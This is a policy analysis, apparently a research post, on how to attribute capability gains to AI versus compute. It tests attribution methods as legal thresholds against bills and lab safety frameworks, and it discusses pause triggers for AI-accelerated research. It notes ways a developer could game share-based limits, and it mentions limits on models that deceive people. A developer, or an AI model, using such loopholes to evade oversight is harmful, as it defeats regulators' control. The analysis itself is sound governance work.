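The real calculation is harder, because oceans take a long time to warm and some of the carbon dioxide leaves the air. Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, compared seven methods and thought two were best suited, a marginal method and the time-sliced method. The time-sliced method takes emissions in the order they occurred. It compares the warming that would follow if all emissions stopped at one date with the warming if they stopped at a later date, and credits the difference to the emissions in between.

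The choice among the seven methods had a small effect, typically changing the shares by up to a few per cent. This was about a fifth of the range that came from other choices, such as which climate model and which gases to use. The choice of method mattered most for regions that had emitted unusually early or late.

An international group of more than 40 researchers studied those other choices for the UN climate talks. The UNFCCC's *Results of the work on scientific and methodological aspects of the proposal* (2008) contains its final report, which gives these examples:

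| Choice | Effect on shares of warming |
|---|---|
| Count emissions from 1990 instead of 1890 | OECD Europe falls from 14% to 11% |
| Use a different dataset for forestry and land use | Latin America falls from 14% to 8% |
| Include gases that form ozone | Middle East rises from 2.0% to 2.4% |
| Count only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | OECD countries gain 21 percentage points, Asia loses 14 |

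Better climate science can't settle most of these. For example, Enting, in *Automatic differentiation in the analysis of strategies for mitigation of global change*, mentions two possible reasons to leave out early emissions, which are that people then understood less about the greenhouse effect and that the records are poor. Neither reason implies a particular start year, but the choice of year greatly affects how much each country would have to cut. Den Elzen, Schaeffer and Lucas (2005), in *Differentiating future commitments on the basis of countries' relative historical responsibility*, found that strict climate targets would require especially large cuts from Europe and Japan, and that counting only emissions since 1990 would spread the cuts more evenly.

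Countries never used the proposal to set targets. Negotiators thought it too complicated and left it out of the draft protocol, which instead specified a percentage for each developed country. They passed the proposal to a technical committee. Brazil was still submitting work on it in 2013, when it sent the UN talks *The importance of historical responsibility in the context of the international regime* (Miguez and Oliveira, 2013).

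Enting found errors in Brazil's first calculation that exaggerated Britain's share roughly threefold, and people were still quoting the figure years later. Researchers often tested their methods on projected future emissions instead of past ones, partly because publishing preliminary figures for actual countries would have caused an outcry.

A theorem picking out one of the seven methods probably would not have saved the proposal. The methods mostly gave similar results, and the remaining disputes were over the start date, which gases to count, and who would pay.

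### One patent in a mop

Inventors often patent one part of a product that needs all its parts to work. If another company copies that part, a court has to decide how much of the money from the product the inventor should get.

The classic American rule comes from *Garretson v. Clark*, an 1884 U.S. Supreme Court case about an improved mop head. The inventor must either use "reliable and tangible" evidence to separate the profits or damages due to the patented feature from those due to everything else, or show that the product's whole value comes from that feature.

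The inventor of the mop head showed only what the whole mop cost and what it sold for. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because he had not separated the value of the patented feature from the value of the rest, and the feature clearly did not account for the entire value of the mop head.

This rule works well when a feature adds the same amount to any product. If a mop with a hook for hanging it up sells for 10 cents more than the same mop without one, the hook is worth 10 cents. But suppose that two inventors improve the mop, one with a better clamp and the other with a better handle, and that the maker's profit per mop is:

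- $2 with neither improvement
- $4 with the clamp alone
- $3 with the handle alone
- $10 with both

Suppose the inventors of a clamp and a handle both sue the maker of a product that uses them. The first inventor shows that the maker would earn $7 less without the clamp, and the second shows that it would earn $6 less without the handle. Both have strong evidence, but they claim a total of $13 when the two improvements together added only $8 to the maker's earnings. The extra $5 is the gain from using the clamp and handle together, which both inventors have counted.

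The rule requires each inventor to separate his contribution from the other parts, but $5 of the gain can't be separated. A strict judge could award the inventors only what each improvement adds alone, $2 and $1, leaving the other $5 to the maker, which invented nothing. A generous judge could award them $13, and the maker would be worse off than if it had never used the improvements. If the inventors sue years apart in different courts, both judges may miss the problem, because each sees only one patent and one plausible number.

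Moorman and the inventor of the mop head both lost because each had to prove how to divide something jointly produced and lacked the evidence. When no unique share exists, the outcome can depend heavily on which side has to prove a share.

### A Shapley value in a royalty dispute

At least one official body, the US Copyright Royalty Board, has used the Shapley value to divide royalties. Lichtman, a law professor at UCLA, describes the case in the Cato Institute's *Shapley Analysis* (2024). The Board, a panel of judges, had distributed about $127 million and had $1 million left to divide between two final claimants. The statute didn't say how to divide the money, but the judges had earlier committed to following the "relative marketplace value" of each claimant's programmes, meaning what the programmes would have earned if the law had not required owners to license them. The judges used the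 Shapley value to estimate this.

Lichtman thinks the case is a cautionary tale. He submitted written testimony to the Board in 2022, so he isn't a neutral observer. He thinks the judges could have used ordinary economic evidence, such as prices in similar markets, and asked the usual questions about costs and competition.

His objection matters because the judges wanted to know what a market would have paid, not what division would be fair in the abstract. A market price depends on things that Shapley's axioms leave out, such as how easily a buyer could find another programme to fill the slot. The Shapley value was still attractive in this dispute because the judges had to distribute all of a fixed sum, and a Shapley division always adds up to the whole.

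### When people accept a conventional split

The state tax formulas have lasted even though everyone involved knows they are partly arbitrary. One reason is that states choose them in advance. Iowa adopted its sales-only formula in 1934, decades before the tax years that Moorman disputed, and a company could look it up before opening a warehouse. Brazil, by contrast, asked countries to agree on a start date when each could already work out which year would favor it most.

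The formulas also use numbers that companies already record, such as payroll to pay their staff and sales to bill their customers. A company can't easily understate these on a tax form without contradicting its other records. It can move some of the things being counted, as the competition for factories shows, but the state still knows what it is counting. Nobody kept such records of cleared forests, which is why Latin America's share of warming could be 14% or 8% depending on the dataset.

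Judges also review the results lightly. They ask only whether the formula's answer is wildly unreasonable, not whether it matches the true share, which may not exist. A company can therefore win without knowing the right answer. Hans Rees' Sons won because even on the accounts most favourable to North Carolina, the state's share was far smaller than the formula's figure. The patent rule requires much more, because an inventor who can't separate his own contribution may get little or nothing even if everyone agrees that it was valuable.

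But light review only works if someone has the authority to impose the formula. Iowa could tax Moorman whether or not Moorman liked its method, and the Royalty Board could impose its division on the two claimants. Brazil, however, needed the agreement of the countries that would have had to make the largest cuts.

Finally, errors in a tax formula usually cost little, because a company pays only slightly too much if a state's share is slightly too high. In 1963, California's method raised the packaging company's tax bill by about $15,000, on worldwide income of $37 million. An arbitrary split is easier to accept in these circumstances than it would be if a small difference in the share decided whether the company could operate at all.

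## Testing each split as a legal threshold

A small difference in AI share can matter more under a legal threshold than under a tax formula. If the limit is 50%, a developer with an AI share of 49% can continue and one with 51% has to stop, even if the difference comes from how electricity was classified.

No law seems to limit the capability gains attributable to AI. Two bills in the US Congress address related subjects, but applying them wouldn't require knowing AI's share of a gain. A published policy plan and the safety policies of AI companies do depend on a similar quantity.

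### What the existing texts measure

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, could sign an agreement to test a developer's new models before release only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build them. The developer could provide a metric it already keeps, or an estimate of how much AI worked without human review, along with the method behind the estimate. The agency would also have to test whether the models can do AI research by themselves.

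The bill sets no limit or penalty, and it doesn't affect developers that sign no agreement. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, says the aim is to find out how fast AI is taking over the work of training AI. A figure for AI's share of the work, such as Anthropic's 26%, would therefore adequately answer the agency's request.

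The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far more drastic. It would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' announcement. In an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban also covered systems that only match human performance. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department has set rules, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils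 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to modify their own functions. Stan instead describes that capacity as a warning sign to watch for. Under both accounts, the bill's test is what a system can do, not how much of a gain it produced.

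Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some companies use the phrase for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only for AI that improves itself without people, as CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains. A ban based on the broad meaning would have applied to systems years ago. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.

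The policy plan *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems to have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". starship006 (2024), a pseudonymous critic, quotes that wording and explains that the plan would allow a coding assistant to correct typos but wouldn't allow a language model to train itself. It is unclear how large a share counts as "major", or whether it is a share of the work or of the result. starship006 gives the example of programmers who let an assistant write a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, so someone has to decide how much time the assistant must save before its role is major.

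The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

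Suppose Kwa's developer started from its 2024 pace. With an uplift of 3.52 and 8 times the compute, it does research 5.09 times as fast, so it takes less than a fifth of the time. AI alone would have doubled the pace. The developer needed both AI and the extra chips to reach a fivefold speed-up, so asking whether the model "caused" it raises the same problem as Mill's question about the scissors.

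The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar problem. One of its levels for machine-learning research applies when developers' use of AI has made progress much faster. Another level avoids the problem because it depends on whether AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Text | What it tests | Needs an attribution? |
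|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI's part in the work, and what the model can do alone | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability and training compute | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | Whether AI has "a major role" | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | How much the model helps researchers | No, but it needs the uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research ability, or a fivefold speed-up that the model causes | Only for the speed-up |
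| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Faster progress as a result of AI | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to replace research teams | No |
| Anthropic | A doubling of progress attributable to AI | Yes |

### What a threshold needs from a number

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban on dangerous AI needs limits as precise as those in nuclear treaties, because companies' lawyers will identify every grey area and advise their clients on how to use it. Nuclear treaties rely on quantities that inspectors can check, such as 8 kg of plutonium, rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity".

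Plutonium is a convenient thing to regulate. Eight kilograms are eight kilograms whatever else is in the building, and nobody can reduce them by buying more uranium. A number for AI's share would need similar properties:

- It should have one value once the facts are known, including the pace under every combination of inputs.
- A developer should be able to compute it from records.
- It should stay the same if someone lists the same inputs under different headings.
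- It should rise when developers do more of what the rule is aimed at, here relying on AI, and not when they do something else.

The four splits to test are the first-in share, the last-in share, the Shapley value and the cost-share split. The cost-share split is growth accounting, which weights each input's logarithmic growth by its share of research spending. If staff and the AI that helps them account for 55% of spending, this split gives AI 43% of Kwa's gain, about the same as its Shapley share.

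| | First-in | Last-in | Shapley | Cost-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value from given facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a given list of inputs | Only if the rule says which year's spending to use |
| Computable from records | No, needs the pace with AI but the old compute | No, needs the pace with the new compute but no AI | No, needs both | Partly, but the uplift is missing |
| Same if compute becomes "chips" and "electricity" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
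| Same if the chips that run AI count as compute | No | No | No | No |
| Rises with AI use | Not always | Yes | Sometimes barely | Depends on the year of the spending |
| Unaffected by buying chips for experiments | No | No | No | No |

In the top row, the cost-share split gives different answers because spending shares can change, though they stay constant at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, labour's share of spending should rise from 55% to 74% between the two dates if the developer spends well. AI then gets 43% of the gain with the starting shares, 63% with the final shares and 52% with their average. A statute could use the average, but it would have to specify this.

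The cost-share split is the closest to being computable from records, since companies know what they spend. They would still need to know the growth in effective labour, which includes the uplift. The last-in share is easier to measure than the first-in share, because a company can take AI away from some teams today and see how much they slow down. To measure the first-in share the same way, it would have to give teams today's AI but only an eighth of today's compute.

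All the splits depend on what counts as AI help. If the uplift is again divided into 1.6 for better models and 2.2 for the chips that run them, counting those chips as compute cuts AI's Shapley share from 43% to 18% and its cost share from 43% to 16%, much as it cut the first-in and last-in shares. A rule based on any of these splits would have to define what counts as AI help.

Compute bottlenecks cause the odd results in the row on AI use. Suppose σ is 0.5 and compute has grown 8-fold. As uplift rises from 1, AI's first-in share climbs to about 19% at an uplift of around 2.2, then falls toward 7% as uplift grows without limit. AI can't do much with the old compute, so its first-in contribution soon levels off, but the total gain keeps growing because the new compute lets AI do more. A developer could therefore lower its measured AI share by using much more AI.

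The Shapley share changes little in this case. It is 50% at an uplift of 3.52 and never exceeds about 52%, however good the AI gets, so a limit of 55% would never apply. Only the last-in share keeps rising, toward 96%.

### A limit of 50%

Suppose a statute says that AI may account for at most half of a capability gain. In Kwa's example, the developer passes if AI's share is measured as first-in (24%), Shapley (43%) or cost share (43%), but fails if it is measured as last-in (62%). The developer's engineers could therefore agree with the regulator's engineers on every fact and still disagree about whether the developer broke the law.

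One can also ask how much uplift each version of the limit would allow. With 8 times the compute and σ equal to 1:

| Split | Uplift at which AI's share reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Last-in | 2.4 |
| Shapley | 5.5 |
| Cost-share | 5.5 |
| First-in | never |

The threshold in the top row would restrict developers quite soon, since Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's staff is 2.83. The one in the bottom row would not restrict anyone buying chips at this rate, because AI's first-in share stays below 39% however large the uplift. That limit is 1 divided by 2.55, the factor by which compute alone speeds up research. The share can reach 50% only if compute grows less than 4.7-fold.

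The Shapley and cost-share rows agree because, at σ = 1, both splits give AI half of the gain exactly when AI alone speeds up research as much as compute alone.

### What happens when the developer buys chips

Suppose the developer's compute grows 16-fold instead of 8-fold, while its models, staff and use of AI stay as they were. Research would then be 16^0.45 = 3.48 times as fast as at the start without AI, and 6.96 times as fast with it. The last-in contribution, the difference between these two speeds, rises from 2.54 to 3.48.

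If a law limits this amount to 3, the developer complies when it uses 8 times the compute but breaks the law when it uses 16 times. It would be hard to explain to a judge why buying more chips violates a limit on AI help.

A limit on AI's percentage share has the opposite problem. Here is how the shares respond when the developer doubles its uplift, and when it doubles its compute instead:

| Split | Kwa's example | Twice the uplift | Twice the compute |
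|---|---|---|---|
| First-in | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Shapley | 43% | 53% | 38% |
| Cost-share | 43% | 53% | 36% |
| Last-in | 62% | 76% | 58% |

Doubling the uplift raises every share, as a rule-maker would want. But doubling the compute lowers every share, because it adds more to the total gain than to AI's part. The developer in Kwa's example would exceed a 40% limit on the Shapley share. It could comply by expanding its compute from 8 times to about 11.4 times the old level, which would speed up its research by 17% even though the rule is meant to restrain AI progress.

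Even the direction of the change isn't reliable. At σ = 0.5, going from 8 to 16 times the compute raises the last-in share from 82% to 84%.

The first-in amount, by contrast, stays at 1.00 whatever the developer buys, because it is calculated without the new chips. This would make a limit based on it stable, but the measure leaves out most of what the AI help now does, since removing that help would reduce the developer's gain by 2.54. At σ = 0.5 the first-in amount can never exceed 1.22, so a limit of 1.5 would allow any amount of AI help.

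A rule-maker could instead limit a ratio, allowing AI to at most double the pace of research. This is close to Anthropic's test. It works well at σ = 1, because AI multiplies the pace by 2.00 whether the developer has the old compute, 8 times as much, or 16 times as much. Buying chips therefore can't move the developer across the limit in either direction.

Unfortunately this depends on σ being exactly 1:

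| σ | AI multiplies the pace by, with the old compute | With 8 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 2.39 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.85 |

At σ = 0.5, the developer starts well under the limit and crosses it when its compute reaches about 1.9 times the old level. At σ = 2, it starts over the limit and gets back under it by buying chips. In the top row, where the inputs are perfect substitutes, the ratio still depends on the order of counting, even though AI's share of the gain does not.

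The ratio is still probably the best of these numbers for limiting AI help. It is 1 when AI does nothing, it rises with uplift at any σ above 0 in this example, and splitting compute into chips and electricity doesn't change it. Research happens at today's compute, so a rule could specify that level for the comparison. That would settle which ratio to use, but not whether a developer should be liable for crossing the limit by buying chips.

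### Fixing a split by statute

Congress could choose a split by statute, for example by specifying the Shapley value, a list of inputs, a starting year and Kwa's formula with σ equal to 1. Anyone who knew the uplift and the growth in compute could then calculate AI's share.

The best argument for this is that a rough conventional number is better than none. The law often uses such numbers. For example, it can set a drinking age of eighteen, even though people don't all mature by that birthday, because a barman can check a date of birth but can't assess maturity. American states have taxed companies by formula for a century on much the same reasoning. A fixed formula would let developers plan and stop them from picking whichever method favors them. It would also give them a reason to record who and what did the research.

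The birthday works, however, because it is easy to check and the customer can't change it, and neither is true of AI's share. With 8 times the compute, an uplift of 2.83, which Kwa infers from Anthropic's code output, gives a Shapley share of 39%. An uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported, gives 45%. If the limit is 40%, the same company is under it by the first estimate and over it by the second. The developer can also change AI's share by buying chips or, unless the statute fixes the list of inputs, by listing electricity separately.

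The argument for using a share is stronger for reporting than for prohibition. If every developer reported a share each year using the same crude method, a regulator could use a sudden jump to decide where to look, even if the level meant little. The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* already allows something similar on a smaller scale by letting the agency ask for an estimate and the method behind it.

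A statute could also increase the amount of outside testing gradually with AI's share, instead of setting a single limit. A developer whose AI share was overstated by two percentage points would then get slightly too much testing, as Moorman may have paid slightly too much tax. This would remove much of the unfairness, but developers would still have an incentive to buy chips.

### Acting on a range

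If no split is correct, a regulator could consider the whole range from 24% to 62% instead of choosing one. These two figures are also the bounds of the core. Under a lenient rule, the regulator would act only when the lowest share exceeds the threshold, and under a strict rule, as soon as the highest share does. With complements, the lowest share is the first-in share and the highest is the last-in share, but the order reverses with substitutes, so a statute should use the terms "lowest" and "highest".

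The lenient rule is very hard to dispute, because when it applies, every order of counting gives AI a share above the limit, and so does every average of those shares, including the Shapley value. But the rule may never apply. In Kwa's example the lowest share can't exceed 39%, and at σ = 0.5 it can't exceed 19%, so a limit of 50% would never be crossed under this rule.

The strict rule suits a rule-maker who thinks that missing a dangerous acceleration is much worse than stopping a harmless one. Its advantage over the other splits is that the last-in share always rises with AI help as long as total research keeps speeding up. Its weakness is that, if AI and compute are strong complements, it catches almost any developer that needs AI to use its new chips. Such a developer will have a last-in share near 100%, even if its main change was a large chip order.

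Choosing between the two rules partly means choosing who bears the burden of proof. The lenient rule requires the regulator to show that AI's share is high under every way of counting, while the strict rule requires the developer to show that it is low under every way of counting. Treaties can shift the burden further. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, provides that unauthorised AI development exceeding the treaty's limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. A law could similarly presume that any large gain is due to AI unless the developer shows otherwise. This presumption would be quick to apply, but the developer would need a fair chance to rebut it, and that would take evidence of what would have happened without AI, which nobody has observed.

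A gentler option is to use the strict rule to trigger an investigation and to prohibit only on stronger evidence. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes something like this for companies' safety policies, with the total speed of progress as the trigger. If a company makes as much software progress in 18 months as it would have made in three years at the 2020–23 pace, it should pause at least temporarily and find out whether AI is the reason. If AI is plausibly the reason, the company should stay paused unless it has strong protective measures, such as security that can keep a hostile state from stealing its models.

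Forethought also requires less evidence if the faster progress is very likely due to AI. In that case, one year's progress in six months is enough to trigger the pause. The required speed is the same, but the company doesn't need to wait as long to rule out a lucky streak.

This order seems right, because a company that argues about causes first might still be arguing when the acceleration ends. "Plausibly due to AI" is also a much easier standard than a percentage. Forethought expects the cause to be "pretty obvious" to people in the company, with surveys and randomised trials to settle any doubt, but that is optimistic in Kwa's example. Compute alone would have made research 2.55 times as fast and AI alone 2.00 times as fast, so either could explain a doubling. A trial that removed AI from some teams would show how much they need it now, but not whether the company should attribute the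 acceleration to the AI or the chips.

### Limits that need no split

A rule-maker who mainly worries that people have too little time to react can limit the total speed of progress, since the time available is the same whether AI or chips caused the speedup. Forethought suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster. If models improve too quickly, a company may not be able to rerun its safety tests often enough, and a whistleblower may not have time to speak up. The proposal exempts a company that would fall behind a clearly less careful rival, which could be a large exemption in a competitive industry.

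A speed limit requires a measure of speed, which is hard to produce, but it doesn't require an order of counting, a list of inputs or an estimate of σ. Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date chosen, so a limit of 3 might or might not have applied. The result also depends on the unit of speed, though a statute can specify one.

Treating all causes alike has a drawback too. Forethought gives a good reason to worry more about speedups from AI than about speedups from chips. New chips take time to arrive and money to buy, and rivals can roughly observe how many a company has. Software progress can accelerate without that delay and without rivals seeing it. A speed limit would ignore this difference and slow down a company that had only built a data centre.

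A speed limit would also miss some changes that a rule-maker might care about. Suppose a developer has an uplift of 4 and lets three quarters of its researchers go. Effective labour is the same as before AI, so the pace of research hasn't changed. Yet AI now does 75% of the labour, and far fewer people understand how the next model works. Splitting the gain wouldn't catch this either, because the gain is zero.

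A limit on AI use would catch this case. For example, Congress could cap the number of chips used to run AI researchers, or require a person to review certain decisions. Companies can log both chip use and reviews. Such a limit also applies before any gain occurs, whereas AI's share of a gain exists only afterwards. The lawyer's essay describes this timing as essential for a rule against catastrophe, since punishing a company after the disaster is no use.

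It is hard to base a legal threshold on a kind of AI use because the meaning of that use can change. A better model does more research per chip, so a cap on chips would become looser every time the models improved. Human review becomes a different kind of check if one person approves a thousand changes a day. AI's share of the work also still doesn't measure its share of the capability gain. starship006 adds that any rule against using AI in research hinders what these companies exist to do, so they would push against its boundaries as hard as they could.

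Other limits ignore AI help and restrict an input that is easy to count, such as the 10^25 operations in the Sanders–Casar bill. Another bill that Sanders introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passes other AI safeguards. The lawyer's essay calls compute caps "blunt proxies" that policymakers will choose if nobody offers anything better and that companies will learn to get around.

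A limit on compute is easy to apply without knowing σ, but its effect on AI's contribution depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, freezing the amount of compute would restrain AI-driven progress quite well, because AI help could not speed up research beyond the 2.22-fold ceiling. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, so greater uplift could still produce the same speed.

The last option is to test what a model can do before anyone uses it for research. The essay favours limits on abilities such as acquiring resources or deceiving people systematically, and Forethought suggests a test for research ability. A company might give the model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them alone won't speed up progress much. The test has to rule out a sudden large speed-up, but it doesn't have to estimate how large any speed-up would be. A rule based on past progress would detect a sudden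 large speed-up too late.

Even this modest test can be wrong in both directions. A model might fail the ten tasks but be extremely useful at an eleventh, such as mass-producing practice environments. Or it might pass all ten at a company whose researchers are waiting for chips, and speed up nothing for a year. Forethought would let a company investigate the second case by giving a few employees access to the model and measuring their productivity. If the company then went ahead, it would review the decision every month for six months.
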